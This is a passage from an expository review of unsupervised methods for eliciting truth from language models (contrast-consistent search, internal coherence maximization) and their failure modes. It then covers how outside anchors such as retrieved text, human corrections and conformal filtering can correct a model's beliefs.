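A model can have low measured incoherence just because it is extremely confident. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used questions that take two steps to answer. A model that is told the answer to the first step should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. When they asked a Qwen model how confident it was, it broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, largely because it reported near-certainty about almost everything. When they measured its confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, it broke the rule 31% of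 the time. The stated confidences were also much worse than the sampled ones at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers. Dragonevskiy found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, whose measured incoherence was close to zero while most of its credences were close to 0 or 1.

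## Searching for truth by coherence alone

Consistency repair changes some of a model's existing answers. Other methods use coherence to find the right answers without any correct examples to learn from. Their designers hope to get accurate answers to questions that people can't check. In some tests these methods have matched training on correct labels, but they pick out whichever pattern is most prominent in the model, which is not always truth.

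### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that a model trained to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters will make errors the raters miss. CCS therefore ignores the model's output and uses its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. It assumes that truth obeys rules that few other features of a model obey. For example, a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

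The method turns each question into two texts, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, to reduce the influence of the final word. A probe, which is a very small classifier, converts the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. If these probabilities are $p_i^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p_i^-$ for the "No" text, training minimises

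$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big)^2 + \min(p_i^+,\,p_i^-)^2\Big]$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the other term adds a penalty unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
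|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, because reversing every label doesn't change the score. The same is true of Thagard's measure of coherence. To calculate accuracy, Burns and colleagues tried both readings of the probe and reported the better one, which requires knowing the correct answers. They note that conjunctions could in principle show which reading is right without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, but reversed labels would mark it true even though they mark one of its parts false.

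Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted to balance the two options) and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead one model by putting wrongly answered questions before each new question, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

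### Any yes-or-no feature can have a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rules in the CCS loss don't single out truth. Take any feature $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability $h$ and the "No" text the probability $1-h$. Substituting these into the consistency term gives

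$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2 = [h-h]^2 = 0$$

The confidence term is

$$\min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0$$

because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's final answer, the average of its two estimates that the answer is "yes", is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h+(1-(1-h))\big] = h$$

With the letter-counting feature, the probe outputs yes for "Are cats mammals?", which has 14 letters, and no for "Are seals mammals?", which has 15. Its loss on both questions is zero.

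Another theorem covers probes that are less than certain, using a corrected loss that treats confidence in "true" and "false" alike. Subtracting each of a question's two probabilities from 1 reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. This works for any selection of questions, so every possible set of answers has a probe with the same loss. Twenty questions have more than a million possible sets of answers, which makes this an extreme case of the many-systems objection.

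The theorems show only that these probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simple probe may be unable to express a feature, and that training may not find the feature even if the probe can express it. Which feature a probe learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, so they ran experiments to find out.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. CCS classified the reviews well on the original prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word perfectly.

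A more realistic test inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at classifying the reviews' own sentiment. A model further trained to follow instructions was more resistant, showing the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected whether the two mentions of "positive" or "negative" matched.

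In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not give her opinion on the text to classify. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies while classifying other topics well. A probe that had simply failed would have done badly on the other topics too.

The consistency rule may also contribute little to CCS's successes. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most, which has no rule about negations. The two methods agreed more often than their separate accuracies would predict. Emmons, whose analysis they cite, estimates that principal component analysis was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

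Adding more rules of logic would exclude crude features such as "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues expect a harder problem to remain. Language models can represent other people's beliefs, which helps to predict what those people write. A political group's beliefs or a superstition may be as consistent as the truth, so a search for consistent features could find those instead. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough such features for people to list them and identify the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are likely to be many.

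### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a different requirement, mutual predictability. It measures how well a model can infer each label in a set from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels $D$ with a high value of

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \ln P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

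Here $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, and $I(D)$ counts logical inconsistencies. The probability comes from a pretrained model, which has gone through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. α weights predictability relative to consistency.

Four statements from the paper show what each part contributes: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The logical rule that two opposite comparisons can't both be true leaves four possible sets of labels if exactly one statement in each pair is true. Knowledge of the concept decides among these sets, because a model that has learned what people mean by "harmless" will most easily predict the labels that favour both honesty and correct code.

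Without the logical rule, labelling every statement "true" could also score well, since each label would be easy to predict from the rest. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, the method labelled everything "true" almost every time on a task that involved judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, this happened rarely and accuracy fell only moderately. They think the method works mainly because of mutual predictability.

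There are too many possible sets of labels to check, so ICM searches step by step. It usually starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the existing ones, and resolves any contradictions by comparing the consistent options. If the new set has a higher score, ICM keeps it. If the score is lower, ICM still keeps the new set with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the negative change in score and $T$ gradually falls. Accepting some worse sets early on helps the search escape poor starting points. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

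The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new examples. Each CCS figure is the highest across all layers and both readings of the probe.

| Task | With correct labels | With ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Identifying true answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | not reported |

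Wen and colleagues write that they first thought these results were too good to be true. They reran the method on files from which they had deleted the correct labels, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code. To check whether the model was just tolerant of bad labels, they also took a set of correct labels and randomly changed enough of them to match ICM's accuracy. ICM's labels worked better than these. They suspect this is because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task.

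The same team used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with professional human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. ICM can bring out only abilities the pretrained model already has.

### A preference for the sun and a guess about authors

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues made up a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave the model pairs in which only one poem mentioned the sun and asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A pretrained model has learned patterns in what makes a good poem, but nothing in the model connects those patterns to this person's taste. Many sets of labels would have been coherent, and only information from the person could have identified the right one.

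The blog post task is the opposite case, because the model already has the relevant information and people don't. Each pair contained one post by a man and one by a woman, and the logical rule was that if post A is more likely to be the man's, post B is not. Five human annotators obeyed this rule perfectly but were right only 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% on the training examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

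ICM reached about 80% under the same logical requirement as the annotators, so that requirement can't explain the difference. The model had learned more about how men's and women's writing differs, and mutual predictability helped bring this out.

### Three stress tests

Standard tests may make such methods look more reliable than they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways in which these tests are unusually easy: truth is the most prominent feature in the data, true and false examples are balanced, and the model can work out the answer to every question. The paper introduces datasets that each lack one of these advantages.

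They ran CCS, principal component analysis and several other methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute. In this procedure, the model labels some examples and then uses those labels as a guide for the next round. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's, but the results are still only indirect evidence about ICM. As in the original CCS study, they used correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", so these probes had slightly more help than they would get in real use.

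#### Features more prominent than truth

In one dataset, the task was to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was right. When the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Superficial changes to one solution had less effect, with added exclamation marks and other punctuation changing the accuracy of most methods by less than five points and a change of grammatical tense by less than two.

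Another dataset labeled political statements separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. All the methods tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but nearly all of them still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt asked about accuracy. Similarly, when the researchers asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

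#### Unbalanced examples

Someone looking for malicious computer commands will usually have many safe examples and few malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues therefore trained the methods on command sequences of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. They measured the chance that a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75.

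Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On maths solutions, CCS did at least as well when all the training examples were wrong as when half were right, but it did much worse when all of them were right. The researchers had expected both extremes to hurt performance.

#### Questions without a factual answer

The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences among the maths solutions. The figure would be 50% if the scores for maths and politics had the same distribution, and close to 100% if the opinions all had intermediate scores. The figure was below 60% for every method, including some that distinguished right from wrong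 maths solutions well.

#### How far easy examples help

People can often label easy questions even when they can't label hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks. With the larger Llama model, the probe scored 0.87 on the computer commands, better than any method trained on the unbalanced examples. With the smaller model, it scored only 0.67, whereas CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced examples.

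Canavan and colleagues also combined the easy labels with the CCS loss, and tried weighted votes among more than a hundred probes. On political statements, only votes among probes from principal component analysis tracked factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. No combination was reliable on all three challenges. They warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

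### The pretrained-prior defence

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) respond to the worry that a search for coherence could settle on a conspiracy theory. They argue that the search is constrained because it scores each story with a pretrained model, which has absorbed a great deal of information about the world. The model serves as a prior, the set of probabilities held before new evidence arrives. Most false stories contradict the model's training text, so they should get low scores even if they are internally consistent.

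Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of the log-probabilities of the answers, each given the ones before it:

$$\chi = \sum_{n}\log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

If the model obeys the rules of probability, this is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. ICM uses a closely related measure, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones.

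They illustrate the measure with an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest divide equally among four combinations, at 17.5% each: mustard or another sauce on burgers, with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mustard is then more common than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries, both by 35% to 30%. Yet the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. A search for coherence can therefore reject the most probable answer to every question, as can a constraint solver that chooses the most probable set of labels.

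Searching for coherence helps when the individual judgements are misleading. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult maths problems and, when instructed, convincing but wrong ones. When Qiu and colleagues used a very small model to score the solutions one at a time, it gave the wrong ones higher probabilities. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probability more than wrong solutions did. The researchers caution that errors a model makes unprompted, or learns to hide, might not show the same pattern.

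### A guarantee that depends on the true answers

The paper also proves a lower limit on accuracy, which requires some correct answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to $N$ questions drawn at random from a larger list. They then choose the set of answers to the whole list that best balances agreement with the known answers against a penalty for sets the pretrained model finds improbable. Let $\chi^*$ be the coherence of the complete set of true answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

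$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\frac{2G+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi^*+\log_2 e$$

The less probable the true answers are under the pretrained model, the larger $G$ is and the weaker the guarantee. The table shows how probable they need to be for a list of 10,000 questions, with 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05. The left column is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the true answers, each given the true answers before it.

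| Typical probability of a true answer | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 23% |
| 0.98 | none |

Even the guarantee of 23% is useless for a list of yes-or-no questions, because tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Actual accuracy could be far higher than the guaranteed minimum, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

Without any known answers, the formula gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a search for coherence can succeed without known answers because the pretrained model's training text serves a similar purpose. They offer an informal argument for this, which they say isn't a proof. They also say that their main theorem, which favours pretrained models as priors, concerns a limit on the worst case and doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in practice.

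Qiu and colleagues are less convincing on another objection, that their method needs a truthful model to begin with. They reply that the true set of answers only has to score better than the average set drawn from the model. But a search that returns the highest-scoring set will find the true set only if it scores higher than every other set. Suppose a model gives a false set a probability of 0.40, the true set 0.35 and another false set 0.25. The true set's score, log₂ 0.35 = −1.51, beats the average of −1.56, but the search returns the first false set.

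Searching harder can also cause problems. Qiu and colleagues had a small model repeatedly answer 100 school maths problems, using its other answers as context. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after forty rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. When the model relied only on its latest answers, its responses sometimes fell into a narrow pattern, so the researchers had it use its original context half the time.

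In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. By the end, an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues measured style, not accuracy, and say they chose the set-up that showed this effect most clearly. Still, the search for coherence settled on one consistent character, which is similar to what Farquhar and colleagues predicted.

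### Widely repeated misconceptions

The defence is weakest for errors that are common in the training text and consistent with each other. Suppose 60% of the writers on a subject share a set of misconceptions, the other 40% don't, and each writer answers in line with their own view 95% of the time. A model that has learned these proportions then answers ten questions on which the two views differ.

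| Set of ten answers | Probability of the whole set | Probability of each answer given the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| All misconceptions | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| All true | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| A particular mixture, five of each | 0.0000002 | 0.12 for a misconception, 0.08 for a true answer |

Qiu and colleagues are right that most false sets score poorly, since nearly all of the 1,024 possible sets mix the two views. But the set containing only misconceptions scores higher than the true set. Asking more questions of the same kind would not change this, because the misconceptions' lead would stay at 3 to 2. Mutual predictability doesn't favour either view, since nine answers from either kind of writer predict the tenth equally well.

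Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training itself favours the truth when true and false text are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong one the error generator could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

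When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59.0%. When the errors all followed a consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solutions between 43.5% and 48.8%. The shortfall below 50% arose largely because the false solutions were slightly shorter, so the models showed no real preference. The exception was a rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution, where the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

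If this result extends to large models, a pretrained model will not favour the truth over a consistent falsehood just because it is true. The truth will need some other advantage, such as more text that supports it or more conflicts between the falsehood and other facts. Real misconceptions often conflict with other facts, but Krestnikov's artificial problems had few such conflicts.

TruthfulQA is better evidence for the defence because its questions target misconceptions that people often repeat. ICM's labels led to an accuracy of 90.9%, while the pretrained model got only about 60% when asked directly. The model evidently had information that separated many popular errors from the truth. ICM may have picked out the true answers because unrelated misconceptions don't predict one another well. True answers all describe the same world, but a person who is wrong about the rainfall in Boston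 may still be right about history.

However, many of these misconceptions are widely known to be false, so a large body of text probably corrects them. Wen and colleagues also can't rule out that the benchmark was in the model's training text, though they give reasons to doubt that this explains the result. With a smaller model, ICM did moderately worse than training on correct labels. A harder test would use errors that hardly anyone has corrected, and researchers would need an independent way to know the right answers.

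### The claim that coherence cannot track truth

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the idea that a pretrained model contains knowledge that a search could find. They describe transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as "coherence engines rather than truth-tracking systems". In their account, a transformer learns which words tend to occur together and continues the pattern. It places "Socrates" near "Plato" because the names often appear in the same texts, without representing either man. Where the training texts are sparse, it continues with something plausible, and nothing in the network marks the result as fiction. They conclude that only a check from outside the model can prevent such errors.

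The results on maths and TruthfulQA count against the strongest version of this claim, that patterns in text carry no information about truth. If that were so, labels chosen only for coherence could not have come so close to the correct ones. "Socrates" and "Plato" appear together largely because one taught the other, so a system that learns the pattern also learns something about that fact. But the patterns are only as reliable as the texts, so the system can also learn a misconception that many texts share.

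Qiu and colleagues' claim that a model can't recognise the limits of its knowledge is harder to dismiss. They suggest that false ideologies usually fail when they conflict with new observations, and cite the moral defence of slavery as an example. BonJour likewise held that a system of beliefs is justified only if it keeps receiving observations. A search that scores answers with a fixed pretrained model receives no new observations, so it can expose only the conflicts that the model can already detect from its training.

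## What outside checks add to a consistent belief set

A search for coherence can miss a misconception that fits everything else the model has learned. Exposing it requires an anchor, which is information from outside the belief set being repaired about whether a statement or rule is true.

An outside check has to depend on the facts independently of the model's beliefs. A survey of a river delta qualifies because its results would be different if the delta were different, whatever the model had answered. Asking the model whether it is sure doesn't qualify, and neither does finding a web page the same model wrote. BonJour wanted his Observation Requirement to give human beliefs a similar connection to the facts.

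Many sources are only partly independent of the model. Someone who writes an encyclopedia article usually has some direct knowledge of the facts, but may have picked up a popular misconception from the same texts as the model.

### Where an anchor enters the calculation

A constraint solver can treat outside information as extra clauses. If $u_k$ is the penalty for rejecting outside report $k$, the solver minimises

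$$\text{total penalty} = \sum_{\text{changed answers } i} w_i + \sum_{\text{broken constraints } j} v_j + \sum_{\text{rejected reports } k} u_k$$

| Anchor | Example | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Verified statement | Someone establishes that a river delta is not a reservoir | Adds a report with a large or infinite $u_k$ |
| Vetted rule | A person confirms that dogs have tails | Adds a constraint or changes its $v_j$ |
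| Retrieved text or tool result | A sentence from an encyclopedia, or a calculator's output | Adds a report, plus constraints linking it to the model's answers |
| Labelled data | Statements with known truth values | Adds no clause, but sets the sizes of $w_i$, $v_j$ and $u_k$ |

Retrieved text needs an extra step because a person or a model has to judge whether it supports or contradicts an answer. ConCoRD uses its second model for this, scoring the link between a text and an answer the same way it scores the link between two answers.

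Labelled data shows how far to trust the model's confidence, but not whether a new statement is true. When nobody can label the hard questions, labels for easy ones can sometimes help, as they did in some of the tests by Canavan and colleagues.

### Which statement is most worth checking

In the river-delta example, the model affirmed premises A and B, which together imply C, but denied C. Taking the rule into account left A and B with probabilities of 0.64 and C with 0.54. Suppose somebody has time to check one statement. Removing the combinations that the result excludes, and rescaling the rest, gives these probabilities:

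| Result of the check | Chance of this result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| A is true | 0.64 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| A is false | 0.36 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C is true | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| C is false | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

If A is false, the rule no longer links B to C, so both return to the probabilities they had before the solver applied the rule. If A is true, C becomes more probable and B less probable, because the contradiction must then come from a wrong answer by the model about B or C.

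C is the best statement to check, by a small margin. If the system gives each statement its more probable label, checking C reduces the expected number of errors from 1.18 to 0.62, while checking A or B reduces it to 0.67. Huntsman and Thomas suggest that a probability near 0.5 may show where a system needs more data, and C's probability is the closest to 0.5. But a statement's links to others also matter. Checking an isolated statement with a probability of exactly 0.5 would reduce the expected number of errors by 0.50, slightly less than the 0.51 reduction from checking A.

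All three statements are false. Checking A would correct the labels of A and C but leave B wrong. Checking C would lower the probability of each premise to 0.44, so a system that labelled each statement by its own probability would get all three right. A solver that picks the single most probable set would still label one premise true, because each set with one true premise is four times as probable as the set with none.

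The difficulty of checking may change the choice. C is so specific that there may be no reference work that covers it, whereas a definition of "river delta" is easy to find.

### Human corrections and supplied sentences

Kassner and colleagues briefly tested how far corrections spread in BeliefBank. After the system had answered the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected every mistaken belief in the store. The system then continued as before, using only the constraint solver for repairs. At the end, F1 and consistency were each two percentage points higher than the corrected beliefs alone could explain, so the corrections had also improved other answers.

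It is unclear how much work this took, because Kassner and colleagues report an average of six corrections without saying what they averaged over. Six is unlikely to be the total for a batch of about 1,250 questions, since the solver's F1 at that stage was only 72.3%. They describe the result as preliminary.

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD with supplied sentences instead of human corrections. They used 2,713 questions from Natural Questions, a standard dataset with known source documents. For each question, they took a sentence with information about the answer from the source document and had the solver treat it as true. The solver then chose among the model's four most probable answers. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, for three model sizes.

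| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.281 |
| Large | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.393 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.423 |

The sentences helped every model, but the solver achieved only 18% to 24% of the possible gain. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the questions and sentences may have been too complex for the model that judged how they were related. The test was also easier than ordinary use, where a system would have to find the right sentence itself.

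In one success, the model's top answer to "What was the first capital city of Australia?" was Canberra. The solver switched to Melbourne when given a sentence stating that Melbourne was the initial capital after federation in 1901. In one failure, the question was when an embryo implants, and the reference answer was around nine days after ovulation. The supplied sentence gave this figure but added that the time could range from six to twelve days. None of the model's four answers matched the reference, and the repair lowered the score. A supplied sentence of this kind can help a solver choose a better answer from those the model proposed, but it can't add a new one.

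### Checking premises against retrieved text

Recent systems retrieve their own evidence. *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to stop an early mistake from causing errors in later reasoning. In the paper's example, a model names the wrong director for a film, recalls that man's date of birth, and gives it as the final answer. A check at the end corrects the director's name but not the date that depended on it.

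CheckRLM checks each paragraph of a model's reasoning as the model writes it. A second model lists the factual claims, a search program finds documents about each one, and the second model corrects any errors before the reasoning continues. On five sets of factual questions, the average score of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, was 21.8 without retrieval, 31.6 with one search before answering, and 45.4 with CheckRLM. Checking during the reasoning consistently beat checking afterwards.

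The second model was larger than QwQ-32B, so some of the gain may have come from its own knowledge, but probably not most of it. On HotpotQA, one of the five datasets, F1 rose from 38.4 to 66.3 with the larger checker and to 61.6 with a checker less than half the size of QwQ-32B.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) checks finished answers. It splits an answer into short claims, retrieves passages about them, and estimates which passages support or contradict which claims. It then calculates a marginal probability for each claim. Every claim starts with a probability of 0.5, so the confidence of the model that wrote it has no influence. Each retrieved passage starts at 0.99, or lower if its source is less reliable.

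One study tested a claim-checking system on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had labelled each claim as supported or not. When the system compared each claim only with the passages retrieved for it, F1 was about 0.7. When it compared every claim with all the passages for that biography, F1 rose to 0.83, because a passage retrieved for one claim often showed whether another was supported.

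These results depended heavily on the model that judged the relations. With a smaller, older model, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.53, and the system marked 16 claims per biography as contradicted instead of 2. Both models used the same passages, so even good evidence can do harm if a system connects it to the wrong claims.

Some systems check whether a premise has any support. *VeriCoT* (2025) tests whether each step of a model's reasoning follows from premises in the supplied text or from common sense. Unsupported steps were the most common fault, and reasoning that passed the test led to correct answers more often than reasoning in general. But a commonsense premise supplied by the model doesn't tie its beliefs to an outside source. The method makes such premises explicit, but a person still has to judge whether they are true.

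Professional fact-checkers have already judged many premises of this sort. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) extracts them from published fact-checks, using each article's links to find the sentences that contain evidence. Rewriting those sentences to make sense on their own improved both retrieval and verification. A solver could use the extracted premises as outside reports, though the paper recommends human oversight when the stakes are high.

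### Withholding a verdict

When no anchor is available, a system can report probabilities instead of choosing between two labels. This would have kept the doubt about the river-delta statements visible.

Marinescu and colleagues call a claim undecided when its probability stays at 0.5 because the retrieved passages neither support nor contradict it. In a typical answer to a question from a history forum, about 10 of the 22 claims were undecided when the system used Wikipedia, compared with about 3 when it used Google Search. Nobody had labelled these claims true or false, so the test doesn't show how many of the extra verdicts from Google Search were right.

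Another option is to show the conflict to a person. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that searches the web for evidence about each checkable step in a model's reasoning. If the sources disagree, or if it finds none, the tool marks the step as a possible factual error and lets the user decide. This catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, since a true but obscure statement may have no source online.

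A system can also drop doubtful claims. It could avoid every mistake by dropping every claim, so a useful test has to measure how many claims it keeps as well as how often they are right.

### A guarantee from labelled examples

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues developed a method for dropping claims, with a guarantee on the result, in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025). They call an ordered list of claims coherently factual if each one can be deduced from the claims before it, the question, and accepted background truths. This standard includes truth, unlike the coherence that a constraint solver optimizes.

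Their method applies to answers that consist of several steps, such as solutions to maths problems:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and draws a graph of which claims rely on which.
2. The system generates five alternative answers and gives each claim a risk score, which is higher if the claim appears in fewer of them.
3. For any risk limit, the system keeps the claims within the limit, except those that rely on a claim it has dropped.
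4. People judge the claims in a set of sample answers. For each sample, the system finds how high the limit can go before an error gets through.
5. The system chooses a limit that would have been safe for enough of the samples, and applies it to new answers.

Suppose a user will accept an error rate of α = 0.1, and people have labelled $n$ = 50 samples. The method picks a limit that is safe for 46 of the 50. If the new answer comes from the same source as the samples, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the answers are ranked by how high a limit they can tolerate. The chance that the limit is safe for the new answer is therefore at least 46/51, or just over 90%. In general,

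$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the filtered answer is coherently factual}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 50 samples, the upper limit is about 92%, so the method isn't dropping far more than it needs to. The smallest error rate it can guarantee with 50 samples, without dropping everything, is 1/51, or about 2%.

The lower limit holds even if the graph is wrong. The upper limit requires an adequate graph and assumes that every unfiltered answer contains an error. Both limits require exchangeability, which means that the new answer and the samples could have come in any order, so a limit set on algebra problems isn't guaranteed to hold for medical questions. The guarantee is also an average over many answers, so it doesn't mean that each one has a 90% chance of being correct.

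On competition maths problems, answers filtered this way were coherently factual 90% of the time and kept close to 80% of the original claims. However, only 64% of the error-free answers at α = 0.1 contained a correct final result. The others were error-free partly because they ended before giving a final result.

The risk score measures agreement among one model's answers, which can be high even when those answers share a misconception. The human labels compensate for this. If the model often repeats the same errors, those errors will also appear in the labeled samples, and the method will have to set a stricter limit. The method therefore uses agreement only to rank the claims and uses the labels to determine how much of that ranking to trust.

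Filtering also worked better when it took account of how claims depend on one another. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave filtered answers back to the model and asked it to complete them. At α = 0.05, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the filter accounted for these dependencies. It fell only to 26% with an earlier method that filtered claims one at a time and often removed a step that later steps needed.

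The method works best on beliefs that follow from one another. The researchers also tried it on biographies, but the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because the facts of a person's life mostly don't follow from one another. Many of BeliefBank's statements about animals would have the same problem. The labels also reflect what the annotators consider true and sufficiently explained, so the guarantee is only as reliable as their judgement.

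### When the anchor is false

Anchors can be wrong too. People misread sources, reference works contain errors, and a search may return a page about something else with the same name. One objection is that anchors only replace trust in the model with trust in a fallible source.

The danger is greatest when a solver gives infinite weight to a false report. Suppose a model correctly labels "a swallow is a bird" and "a swallow has feathers" as true, with a confidence of 0.9 in each. A source wrongly reports that swallows have no feathers, and the designer does not let the solver overrule this report. Since birds have feathers, the solver must then mark "a swallow is a bird" as false, along with "a swallow is a songbird" if the set includes it. The solver would have to do this even if the model's confidence were 0.999999.

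Errors can also spread from premises to conclusions. If somebody records both river-delta premises as verified, the solver has to mark the false conclusion as true. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) describes effects in both directions in a system that calculates probabilities instead of choosing labels. Setting a fact's value changes the probabilities of the conclusions that follow from it, and setting a conclusion to false lowers the probabilities of its premises. An outside check therefore also affects beliefs that nobody has checked, correcting them if its result is right and corrupting them if it is wrong.

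If the solver has to accept a false report as true, the resulting beliefs may still look consistent. When the report contradicts only the model's answers, the solver changes those answers, and no contradiction remains to reveal the error. The solver finds no solution if two reports it has to accept contradict each other, which shows that something is wrong.

If the penalty for rejecting the false report is finite, the model's answers can outweigh the report. With log-odds penalties, changing both correct answers about the swallow carries a penalty of about 2.20 per answer, or 4.39 in total. The solver rejects the false report only if the penalty for doing so is less than 4.39.

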